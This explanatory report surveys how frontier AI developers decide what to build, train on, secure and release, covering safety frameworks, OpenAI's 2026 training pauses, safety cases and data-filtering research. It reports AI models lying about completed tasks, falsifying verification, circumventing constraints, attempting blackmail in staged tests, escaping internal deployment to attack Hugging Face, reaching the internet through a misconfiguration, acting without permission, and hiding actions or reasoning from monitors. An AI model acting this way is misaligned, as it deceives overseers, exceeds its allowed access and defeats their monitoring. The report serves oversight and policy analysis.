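# What frontier AI developers decide: what to build, which data to train on, how to secure it and how to release it

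## The decisions and where they fall in making a model

A frontier developer is a company that trains general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are the usual examples. Before releasing a model, its developer decides what kind of model to build, which data to train it on, how well to protect the model, who may use it and in what form, and which safeguards and instructions go with it. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) argue that much of the danger to public safety could come from a small number of such decisions, such as whether to start a large training run or deploy a finished model.

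### From random numbers to a product

A model is a mathematical function that takes in numbers and produces other numbers. Ketan Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), starts with an example from school algebra, y = 3x + 1. A person picked the 3 and the 1, which determine the value of y for any x. In a frontier model, the corresponding numbers are called weights. There are far too many to pick by hand, and people can make little sense of them by looking. Software turns a user's text into numbers, multiplies them through many layers of weights, and turns the result back into text. Anyone who has the weights and suitable computers can run or alter the model.

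Training is the search for good weights. The developer starts with more or less random values. A learning algorithm then repeatedly feeds in an example, compares the output with the right answer and adjusts the weights so that the next output is a little closer. In a toy example, the right rule is y = 3x + 1, but the model has 2.5 in place of the 3. When x is 2, it outputs 6 instead of 7. The algorithm raises the 2.5 to 2.6, which raises the output to 6.2.

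Pretraining, the first stage and the one that uses the most computing power, applies this procedure to an enormous body of material, much of it text from the internet. The model receives the start of a sentence and has to predict the next token, which is roughly a word or a piece of one. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026). During training, the developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the current weights that can each be run as a model. Checkpoints let the developer resume training after a crash and test the model partway through.

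Pretraining produces a base model, which can continue a text and do little else. Developers then make it useful through post-training, which includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. In fine-tuning, the developer trains the model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as instructions paired with good responses. Fine-tuning can also teach the model to refuse certain requests, such as those for advice on making weapons. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, each answer gets a score, and the algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The scores can come from human preferences, usually through a second model trained to predict people's ratings, or from an automatic check that a calculation is right or a program works.

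Ramakrishnan credits training on automatically checkable answers with most of the recent improvement in coding and mathematics. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise finds that gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from using more computing power when the model is run, and less from making models bigger. A worrying ability may therefore first appear after the company has chosen the pretraining data and paid for the pretraining run.

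A model is also different from the product built on it. ChatGPT, for example, combines several models, such as GPT-5, with a chat window, web access and other software. Safeguards can be in the model or in the software around it. Refusals learned in fine-tuning are in the model's weights, while a filter that screens questions and answers is usually separate software. Someone who obtains only the weights can remove the refusals with further training and may avoid the filter entirely. A reassuring test of the product may therefore not show how the model behaves on its own.

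### A moving frontier, and what counts as risk

"Frontier" is a relative term. The *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a set of company pledges from May 2024, define frontier AI as general-purpose systems that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models", in AGORA's copy of the text. Koessler and colleagues noticed that an earlier version had "today's most advanced models", and that without "today's" the category changes as the technology advances. Their examples were GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini Ultra. A company can therefore drop out of the category if it doesn't improve its models. Less than two years later, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* listed GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and newer models have since passed those.

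Koessler and colleagues define risk as the combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. Both parts are needed because risks with the same expected cost can differ in important ways. In a hypothetical example, a one-in-100 chance of $10 million in damage and a one-in-a-million chance of $100 billion in damage both have an expected cost of $100,000. Few people would treat them alike, since a company or an insurer can absorb the first loss and perhaps nobody can absorb the second. The definition leaves out benefits, which some business standards include in "risk"; here they are considered later, when someone has to judge how much risk is worth taking. Koessler and colleagues also exclude risks to the company itself, such as lawsuits or a damaged reputation.

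Harm can come about in different ways, which need different remedies. In misuse, a person intends harm and the model helps, while in an accident nobody intends harm. Ramakrishnan cites the example of OpenAI's Operator, an agent (a system that carries out tasks on a computer by itself), which bought $31 worth of eggs on its user's credit card without being instructed to. Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* classes this as a malfunction, along with ordinary errors. Loss of control is worth treating separately because after an ordinary accident the developer can still switch the system off and repair it.

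These classes of risk overlap. A thief who strips the safeguards from a stolen model commits misuse, but careless security made it possible. The same report has a further class, systemic risks, for effects of AI's spread through the economy, such as lost jobs. No single developer's decision determines those effects.

### The decisions in order of time

The table lists the decisions in the order they first come up. The stages overlap, and a developer returns to most of these choices several times.

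| Decision | When the developer makes it | What it fixes for later choices | Can the developer undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to build | Before gathering data and computing power; again when choosing the post-training | The range of abilities to expect and test for, and how much data and computing power the project needs | Mostly. The company can stop a run or shelve a model, but does not get the money and time back |
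| Which data to use | Before pretraining, and before each round of fine-tuning | What material the model can learn from, and so how much the safeguards have to hold back | Cheaply before the run. Afterwards, a full reversal means training again |
| How well to secure the model | Before the first checkpoint worth stealing exists | Whether the developer still controls who has the weights when it comes to decide on access | Security can rise at any time, but that does not bring back a stolen copy |
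| Who gets access, and in what form | Before staff start using the model; again before outsiders do | Who can alter the model, and which safeguards can work at all | Access through the developer's servers: yes, for future use. Downloadable weights: no |
| Which safeguards and guidance to add | During post-training and while building the product, then for as long as people use it | What a given user can get out of the model, and what the developer can learn from its use | Yes, while the developer runs the model. Not in copies that others hold |

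The options in the fourth row differ most sharply. With API access, the model stays on the developer's or a host's servers and users send it requests over the internet. The company can watch for suspicious use, tighten a filter, close an account or withdraw customised versions that customers have made through the API. With open weights, which anyone may download, the company loses these controls as soon as it publishes the model. Anyone with some technical skill can fine-tune the safeguards away, and Ramakrishnan describes publication as irreversibly giving the world every capability the model has, including those that only hostile fine-tuning would bring out. Structured access falls between these two forms and depends on who the user is and what they will use the model for.

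Publishing a model's weights is irreversible, and developers must decide whether to do it without knowing everything the model can do. A little fine-tuning or added software can considerably improve a model's performance on a task, and the best methods may be discovered only after release. A developer can restrict access to a hosted model that turns out to be more capable than tests suggested, but can do little more than issue a warning if the weights are already public.

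Developers can't fully reverse hosted access either, because customers keep the answers they received before their accounts were closed. Those answers can be used to train another model, a technique called distillation. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some researchers have produced highly capable models by fine-tuning on as few as 1,000 examples from a leading model, and the technique also works on closed models. Distillation still gives away much less than publishing the weights, because it takes effort and the new model may not match the original.

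The table lists the decisions in the order they are made, but the choice of data depends partly on the access decision, which comes fourth. A developer that plans to publish the weights cannot rely on filters or account bans, so more of the protection has to come from what the model never learned. The developer should therefore consider access when it chooses the data. If it thinks about release only after training, its model may be suitable only for hosting.

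### Risk before release

A model can cause harm well before its launch, although public debate tends to focus on launch day, because its weights are files that somebody can copy. Ramakrishnan treats insiders and outside attackers, including hostile states, as sources of misuse risk on a par with deliberate release. A thief gains much the same powers as an open release would provide, but without the warnings and documentation that a developer might publish, and the developer may not notice the theft. Security has to be in place while the model is still in training, at a level that depends on which attackers the company expects.

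The other early exposure is internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that made it. Developers do this mainly to speed up their own AI research, but also to test and monitor other models. Internal deployment involves no launch and often no outside scrutiny, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* singles it out as an area where the public and policymakers know particularly little. Ramakrishnan quotes questionnaire answers in which companies reported models circumventing constraints, falsifying verification and lying to users about whether they had completed a task. He also cites staged experiments in which models attempted blackmail, but adds that researchers dispute what those show. The companies' reports are better evidence because they describe failures the companies say they have seen, but they give little information about how often these occur.

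Ramakrishnan describes an episode in July 2026 as the first known case of a misaligned, internally deployed model escaping from a frontier company and causing trouble outside it. He relies on a technical timeline that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, published on 27 July under the title *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*. One episode doesn't show how often such escapes happen, but it does show that a model can cause trouble outside the company even when it is only used internally.

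### Company safety frameworks

A safety framework is a document in which a developer states in advance how it will test its models for severe dangers and what it will do if it finds them. It centres on if-then commitments, under which the company adds stated protections or stops if a model reaches a stated capability threshold, such as giving a novice real help with a biological weapon. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, dates the first framework to September 2023. Frameworks became an industry-wide undertaking at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, where sixteen companies promised to publish one by the next summit, in France, to assess risks before deployment and, as appropriate, during training, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds. The UK government's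 page *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more organisations had joined by February 2025; METR counts four. The pledges were voluntary, and companies kept them unevenly. By December 2025 METR listed twelve published frameworks, and a comparison with the Seoul list shows that only ten of the sixteen original signatories had published one. All twelve frameworks cover safeguards at deployment and eleven cover the security of the weights, but only eight set conditions for halting development. OpenAI's applies earliest in the making of a model, since its highest tier requires safeguards during development whether or not the company plans to deploy. Companies can also weaken their frameworks. Semafor (2026), in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, reported that Anthropic's new version of February 2026 had dropped its pledge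 to pause development when safeguards were inadequate.

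## Choosing what to build

A developer deciding what to build has several questions to answer, and it can be cautious on one while being bold on another:

- Scale: how many weights should the model have, and how much data and computing power should go into training it?
- Generality: should the model handle almost any subject, or mainly one field?
- Autonomy: should it only answer questions, or also act as an agent, using tools such as a web browser over many steps without a person approving each one?
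- Trained capabilities: which skills should the company teach on purpose, for instance by setting the model thousands of programming tasks in reinforcement learning?
- Readable reasoning: will people be able to follow how the model gets to its answers?
- Whether to train the model at all.

What a model can do depends on the tools it is given as well as its trained capabilities. A large model that can only answer questions can't break into a server by itself, while a much smaller one with a command line and an internet connection might. Trained capabilities are hard to limit because skills transfer. A model that learns to find flaws in software so that programmers can fix them has also learned much of what an attacker needs. Sometimes the developer wants that skill anyway. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI expects models to do most security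 work soon, including defence against other models.

### The decision to start a large run

Before a large training run, someone at the company has to decide whether to go ahead. Cancelling costs least before pretraining, when the company has spent little of the run's budget. The company faces the same decision before each big round of reinforcement learning and whenever it wants to restart a run it has stopped.

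Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*, lists what a company could disclose at this point to the public or to its government: the expected dates, the computing power, the kinds of data, the abilities it expects and whether they come near a risk threshold, the security measures, and who will test the model and for how long. He argues that disclosure would take little effort because companies already hold this information, although they may regard some of it as commercially sensitive. Outsiders could also check whether the length of the run, the computing power and the amount of data are consistent, and should ask about any mismatch.

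A rule of thumb connects some of these numbers. For a standard language model, the computing needed for pretraining is about

6 × parameters × training tokens,

where the parameters are the weights. The 6 comes from counting arithmetic. To process one token, the computer does roughly one multiplication and one addition for each weight, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more.

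Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company plans to train a model with 500 billion weights on 20 trillion tokens of text. Training takes about 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 6 × 10²⁵ operations. If the company has 50,000 chips and each does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the run takes 3 million seconds, or about 35 days. A company that reported a ten-day run with the same model, data and chips would need to explain the difference.

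If a model uses only some of its weights for each token, the rule counts only those weights. It leaves out reinforcement learning, in which the model has to produce large numbers of answers as well as learn from them. And a model half the size trained on twice the text needs the same computing power, so the total isn't enough to identify which model the company is building.

Computing power is a fairly good guide to a model's average performance. Researchers have found that a model's average error in predicting text falls smoothly as the developer adds computing power, weights and data in the right proportions, a pattern known as a scaling law. The average covers predictions about every subject in the data, so sudden progress on one small subject barely changes it. For example, knowledge of how to culture a particular virus might affect one prediction in many millions.

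Forecasting is even harder for tasks with many steps, because a modest improvement at each step can make a model much more likely to complete the whole task. If an attack on a computer network needs ten steps in a row to go right, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time will complete the attack about 11% of the time. At 95% per step, it will succeed about 60% of the time. (These numbers are also invented, and they assume that the model can't go back and correct a mistake.)

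Some evidence suggests that abilities can arrive this quickly. *A Brief Assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, an early critique of company safety policies, cites research in which in-context learning (picking up a task from examples in the user's request) emerged fully over a fivefold increase in computing power. The critique infers that a model's risks could change within a threefold increase or less, so a company that tests only at wide intervals might miss the change. Belfield likewise expects even careful forecasters to be surprised, and wants companies to monitor abilities during the training run.

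A sensible company therefore approves a training run only conditionally. Before the run, it sets its security for the upper end of the forecast rather than the middle, schedules tests of checkpoints, and decides which results would make it stop. The policies that METR compared typically include testing during training as well as before and after deployment.

### Specialised and non-agentic designs

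Most frontier developers build general agents, but a developer can instead specialise. In April 2026, OpenAI announced a model for biology, drug discovery and medical research in *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research*. The model should help scientists pull evidence together, form hypotheses and plan experiments, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind, a reasoning model built for life sciences research*. OpenAI gives access only to organisations it has vetted, and eligible organisations anywhere in the world have been able to apply since September.

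A company that builds a specialised biology model can offer strong biological abilities to laboratories without offering them to everybody. This reduces risk only if its general model gives users less help with biology, either because the company removed relevant material from the training data or because the model's safeguards work. If the general model helps just as much, the specialised model adds to the risk.

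GPT-Rosalind is also broader than a program that only predicts the shapes of proteins. OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind* describes an update that combines the agentic coding and tool use of GPT-5.5, a general model, with greater strength in medicinal chemistry and genomics. A specialised model can thus be a capable agent. This one specialises in a field where misuse could be catastrophic, and its safety depends heavily on which customers OpenAI chooses.

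In 2025, Yoshua Bengio and co-authors proposed a more radical alternative called Scientist AI, a system that would explain and predict but have no goals of its own. One part would form theories about the world from data, and another would use those theories to answer questions, giving probabilities that reflect how uncertain the evidence is. The design is attractive because a system without goals has no reason to deceive people or resist being switched off. Scientists could use it for research, and developers could use it as a guard on agents, to estimate how likely a proposed action is to cause harm and block the action if the probability is too high.

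The obvious objection is that people would turn the system into an agent. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* makes this objection to the general idea of keeping AI as a tool. He argues that if a system has no goal, people will give it one, and if a human in the loop slows things down, they will remove the human. He expects competition to push companies to do the same. The conversion could be simple. A program could repeatedly ask the system which action is most likely to achieve some aim and carry out the answer.

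This seems right about a system that anyone can copy or query without limit. It counts less against using the system as a guard, because a guard is useful when other people have built agents. But a non-agentic system could still answer a terrorist's question about a pathogen, so the design addresses loss of control much better than misuse. The 2025 paper also proposes the approach without a frontier-scale system to show that it can match agents on useful work.

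### Reasoning that people can read

Many current models write out intermediate steps, called the chain of thought, before they answer. Developers can read these steps and may notice a bad plan before the model carries it out. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gives the example of a model that writes down its intention to cheat. A model that cheats without writing this down is harder to catch. OpenAI uses the term monitorability for how easily such behavior can be caught, and measures it during training and before deployment.

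Developers can lose this advantage through their training methods. Suppose an automatic grader reads the chain of thought and gives a low score whenever it finds a plan to cheat. The model can raise its score either by not cheating or by cheating without writing down the plan, and the grader scores both the same. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI's guidelines of September 2026 would therefore keep graders from seeing the reasoning at all. A developer could also lose readability by designing a model to reason more in internal numbers and less in words.

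Reading all this text takes computing power. OpenAI's monitoring system starts with detectors that inspect the model's internal activity at every token, and passes suspicious cases to automated investigators that examine the model's actions and whatever reasoning is available. In August 2026 OpenAI put the overhead at roughly 20% of the computing power used to run the monitored models. Even when reasoning is readable, a model may not write down what actually drives its behaviour. Readable reasoning is still worth protecting, because a monitor that has access only to actions may not detect a plan until the damage has begun.

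### "Someone else will build it"

Why would a company that thinks a model is dangerous build it? Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, answers in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that holding back deprives people of AI's benefits or leaves the technology to authoritarian powers, while building too fast is reckless. He wants to build carefully and draw other companies along. As an argument about risk, the general case for a careful developer has five premises:

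1. If the careful developer holds back, a careless one will build a comparable model anyway.
2. The careful developer's model will be less dangerous.
3. Building it will make the careless developer's model less likely or less harmful.
4. The careful developer will stay careful under competition.
5. Nothing else the careful developer could do would reduce the risk more.

People often leave out the claim that building changes what the careless developer does. If that claim is false, the world gets two dangerous models. The table illustrates this with invented numbers and approximates the combined risk by adding the small probabilities.

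| What happens | Chance the careless company builds | Chance its model then causes a disaster | Chance the careful company's model causes one | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The careful company holds back | 90% | 10% | 0% | 9% |
| It builds, and the careless company carries on as before | 90% | 10% | 2% | 11% |
| It builds, and its safety methods spread | 90% | 6% | 2% | 7.4% |
| It builds, and the careless company hurries to keep up | 100% | 12% | 2% | 14% |

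The careful company's model is much safer in every row where it exists, yet building lowers the total in only one of them.

If one company declines to build a model, others may build a comparable one anyway. Amodei estimates, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, that American developers are seldom more than a few months apart and seldom lead Chinese developers by more than six months to a year. If so, one company's abstention would probably delay the model by months rather than prevent it. But followers stay close partly by learning from leaders, including by training on their models' answers, and a leader that stopped would give them less to learn from. A delay of months may also matter. Amodei himself thinks that an extra year or two spent on alignment, the work of making models behave as people intend, could greatly reduce the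 risk. And if every company builds because it expects the others to, the expectation is true only because they all act on it, and an enforceable agreement could make it false.

Incidents in the past year have weakened the claim that a careful company's model will be safer. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 belonged to OpenAI, which had a published safety framework, and Amodei acknowledges similar though less severe incidents at Anthropic. Care may well reduce the danger from present models. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate" for the far more capable ones companies are racing to build. Who builds such a system matters much less if nobody knows how to control it.

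Amodei's main evidence that a careful company changes how others behave comes from hiring. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had attracted them to Anthropic. After a few such messages, he writes, the other companies become much more interested in that practice. This is plausible, but it's an anecdote from the head of the company whose strategy is in question. He also concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field, and Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic's racing leads others to race as well. Amodei says in a footnote that a company can still improve others' behavior when it isn't in the lead, though less powerfully, which weakens the case for leading.

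A careful company may not stay careful. Anthropic's record is mixed. In February 2026 it dropped its pledge to pause, but in November it delayed a training run. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely, but outsiders can't easily check what a company believes.

A developer can instead study safety on less capable models, choose a less dangerous design, or campaign for rules that bind everyone. Amodei argues that how to build AI matters, as well as whether to build it. He thinks stopping is neither feasible nor desirable, but he now asks for laws that could block training. The argument for building seems strongest for a company that trails the leader and publishes its safety methods, and weakest for the leader.

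### How OpenAI changed course in 2026

OpenAI stopped work on its models twice in the summer and autumn of 2026 and cancelled one release. These decisions covered different things, although headlines tended to call them all pauses or cancellations.

After the Hugging Face incident in July, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet, then reviewed these jobs one by one. On 18 August it announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller-scale training and evaluations continued.

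OpenAI's second stated reason for slowing down was that on 7 August it had concluded that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of cyberattack ability, at which its *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development. OpenAI's earlier monitoring had not covered every run in which models used tools. It now required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and testing with tools on its more capable models, and for any use of Astra with tools.

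The next halt came within weeks, after a research model in training exploited a misconfiguration in OpenAI's network on 20 September and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The safeguard failed even though OpenAI had spent August hardening its research environments, but the halt suggests that the company was willing to stop quickly when that happened.

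On 28 September the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the newspaper that the model was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and hadn't done, according to a quotation in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. She said it was also worse about pushing ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes reaching for outside tools when that might be unsafe.

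OpenAI abandoned the release but kept the base model, which it hopes to use for further reinforcement learning and later versions of GPT-6. That makes sense if the faults came from post-training, but the next version may inherit any that came from pretraining. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the decision part of the normal course of business, since users would not have liked the model. If he is right, the episode is weak evidence of what OpenAI would do with a dangerous model that users did like.

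### Safety cases for training runs

On the same day, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that structured safety documentation "should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. A safety case is a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe in a given context (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). Safety-critical industries have long used them. OpenAI's proposal went further than *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), which suggested safety cases as a way for developers to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

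A simple case for a run might claim that the model is unlikely to attempt an attack, that the sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) would contain it if it tried, and that monitors would catch it in time if it got out. Each claim needs its own evidence. OpenAI's guidelines follow this pattern, with requirements for alignment training, containment and monitoring. Bu Shuqing (卜淑情) describes the accompanying procedure in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. A colleague who did not help write the case looks for flaws in it and writes a dissent report, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, training stops automatically. Finding a flaw that might invalidate the case triggers a plan to pause every run that depends on it.

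The individual veto is a real change from the *Preparedness Framework*, under which OpenAI's leadership can reject the recommendations of an internal advisory group. But the people with the veto still work for the company that wants the model. The guidelines also cover only reinforcement learning, not pretraining or the use of finished models. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration because each new level of ability adds complexity that makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

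Developers may also be overconfident that their safeguards are independent. If each of the three claims in the simple case had a one-in-ten chance of being wrong (an invented figure) and the failures were unrelated, all three would fail together once in a thousand runs. But a capable model could use the same hacking skill to escape the sandbox and hide its actions from the monitor, so the failures would be related. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found an exploit in OpenAI's internal system that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

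### Since October 2026

OpenAI resumed training its most advanced models on 1 October, after cutting the training environment off from the live internet and having teams of agents try to break out of it. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company says it fixed. OpenAI also told METR and Redwood that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the repairs when they published their findings on 22 October. In November OpenAI announced that a model must now pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before public release.

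On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, or later if safety work had not progressed enough. He said that no particular incident had prompted the delay. WPXI also reports an estimate by METR that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Six weeks is a modest delay at that pace. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* adds that Amodei presents the company's voluntary measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

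He wants the law to go further. Companies would have to assess risks whenever they start training a frontier model, and regulators could block training that posed an unacceptable risk. Companies would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successors, except for safety work. The concern is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with less and less human involvement. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* quotes OpenAI as saying that nobody should pursue a fully autonomous version "unless and until it can be done safely".

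Amodei prefers limits on ability to caps on computing power, but his essay doesn't propose specific thresholds. OpenAI published its own proposal for shared limits a few hours later, as the Greek outlet InfoCom reports in *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Companies would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before a model passed each agreed level. At the first level, the test would focus on whether people could still monitor the model. OpenAI argues that common standards would remove the competitive disadvantage of caution, which it says it faced when it paused without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. The proposal does not specify who would enforce the limits.

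OpenAI favours setting the levels by perplexity, alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Because perplexity is an average, it can miss changes in specific abilities, the same weakness that makes dangerous abilities hard to forecast from computing power. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, concedes that the figures are hard to compare between laboratories and miss improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore stay within its perplexity limit while post-training made it much better at hacking. OpenAI has published its own models' scores, but outsiders can't verify them because they come from its internal code.

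## Choosing what the training data contain

Much of the text for a large pretraining run comes from the web, so it includes recipes and court rulings but also virology papers, hacking guides and stories about machines that turn on their makers. A developer can remove some of this text before training, which is called data filtering, and can also add or rewrite text. Choosing where to get the text is a separate decision that raises problems of copyright, consent and poisoning (planting documents to corrupt a model).

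Two other measures have the same aim as filtering but are applied after the model has learned hazardous knowledge. In refusal training, the developer teaches the model to decline certain requests. In unlearning, the developer tries to remove the knowledge through further training. One unlearning method pushes the model's internal activity on hazardous text towards a random pattern while keeping its response to other text the same.

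Both can leave the knowledge in place. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested circuit breaking, a method much like unlearning, by fine-tuning the protected models on Wikipedia text unrelated to biological weapons. The protection soon failed. Models that had never seen the hazardous material gained no knowledge of it from the same fine-tuning. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) cite unlearning methods that failed after fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples. They argue that filtering lasts longer because "a capability that was never learned cannot be reactivated by a downstream user".

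### How a filter works

Nobody can read trillions of words, so software has to choose what to remove. O'Brien and colleagues built a filter with two stages:

1. A keyword screen checks each document against a list of terms, which a language model had extracted from about 24,000 biology documents. A document with fewer than two of the terms goes straight into the training data. About 92% of documents pass this way.
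2. A classifier, which is a small language model trained on labelled examples, reads the rest. It estimates how likely each document is to be hazardous, and the filter removes those above a chosen threshold.

The second stage is there because a keyword's meaning depends on context. "Virus" might refer to a disease or a computer program. The first stage is there because it takes very little computing power, and with it the whole filter used less than 1% as much as the training run.

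Even an accurate classifier removes mostly harmless documents if hazardous ones are rare. Take a million documents, of which 0.1% are hazardous, and a classifier that catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest (all invented figures). There are 1,000 hazardous documents, and the classifier catches 950 of them. There are 999,000 harmless ones, and it flags 9,990. The harmless share of what it removes is

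9,990 ÷ (9,990 + 950) ≈ 91%.

The filter has removed only 1% of the harmless documents, but these are largely ordinary biology and chemistry that resembles the hazardous kind. A company that hopes to sell its model to laboratories would want to keep them. The training data still contain 50 hazardous documents. Lowering the threshold would catch some of them but also remove more ordinary science.

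The example also shows how published accuracy figures can mislead. Researchers often report an F1 score, which combines the share of hazardous documents that a classifier catches with the share of its flags that are correct. This classifier would score 0.97 on a test with equal numbers of hazardous and harmless documents, but 0.16 on the million documents above. A keyword screen helps by removing harmless documents, such as football reports, before the classifier can wrongly flag them. But the screen may also miss a hazardous document in slang or another language, which the classifier would then never check.

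O'Brien and colleagues preferred to remove too much data rather than too little. For the main part of pretraining, they skipped the classifier and removed every document that contained two or more listed terms, about 8% of the total. Their results are therefore mostly evidence about the effects of a crude filter.

### What filtering achieves

The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering. They measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on biology that is related to biological weapons but fairly harmless in itself. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the original test, compared with 25% for random guessing, so they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. On a harder version, in which the model never sees the options side by side, the models trained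 on filtered data did no better than chance. They showed no overall loss of general knowledge or common sense.

The team then fine-tuned the filtered models on the kind of text it had removed. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training, on 305 million tokens. That was more than ten times what safeguards added after training could withstand, but those safeguards are very weak. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) that an attacker could reverse the filtering for less than $100 of computing power. Suitable text may be harder to get. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the WMDP documents and tests cost over $200,000 to produce.

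Anthropic reported a smaller effect in the same month. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, trained pairs of models on equal numbers of documents, with material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons filtered out for one model in each pair. Filtering lowered accuracy on hazardous questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since guessing gets 25%, the filter removed about a third of the model's accuracy above chance, with no significant loss on harmless tests. Even the unfiltered model did little better than chance, though, and Anthropic described its size only as "medium", so it's hard to say how the same filter would affect a capable model.

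Chen and colleagues compared six kinds of classifier on artificial test documents, and the best was a large model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with written instructions on what to flag. But when they added it as a second stage of filtering, it failed, and the trained model did slightly better on hazardous questions than it would have with no filter. They suspect that real web pages differed too much from the test documents. If so, developers can't trust a filter until they have trained a model on the filtered data, which is expensive.

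Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed words and phrases from the training data instead of whole documents. This keeps the harmless parts of a document and can remove a single hazardous sentence from an otherwise harmless one. Their models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights, too few to show dangerous abilities, so they used medical knowledge as a stand-in and tried to remove it while keeping knowledge of biology. The largest filtered model did as badly on medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one 7,000th of the computing power. If weights and data are reduced in proportion, the unfiltered model would have roughly 20 million weights instead of 1.8 billion. Removing whole documents had a smaller effect, equivalent to training with about one 30th of the computing power.

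They also compared filtering with unlearning. The largest unlearned model regained its medical ability with one-thirteenth of the fine-tuning text needed by the model trained without the flagged words. Removing those words also made refusals easier to teach. After the same refusal training, the model trained without them refused medical questions twice as often as an unfiltered model and still answered ordinary ones. The model trained without whole medical documents refused medical and ordinary questions at nearly the same rate.

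These results depend on accurate labels. When Rathi and Radford deliberately added small errors to their labels, the filter became much weaker. A classifier also picks out text about a subject, which may not be the text that makes a model good at it. *Bergson* (2026), which describes software for tracing a model's abilities back to its data, tests the more direct approach of filtering by measured influence on a 7-billion-weight model. Removing the 10% of tokens with the most influence on biosecurity knowledge raised the model's error on that subject by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for a random 10%.

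Maiwald and colleagues studied specialised biology models, whose developers usually publish the weights. Their models had from 8 million to 3 billion weights and learn from protein sequences much as a language model learns from text. Leaving viral proteins out of the largest model's training data clearly worsened its predictions of how mutations affect those proteins, but not its predictions for other proteins. Most of the effect came from one family, the retroviruses, and there was almost none in the family that includes influenza. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored the lost performance for at most about $80 of computing power.

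### Where the evidence stops

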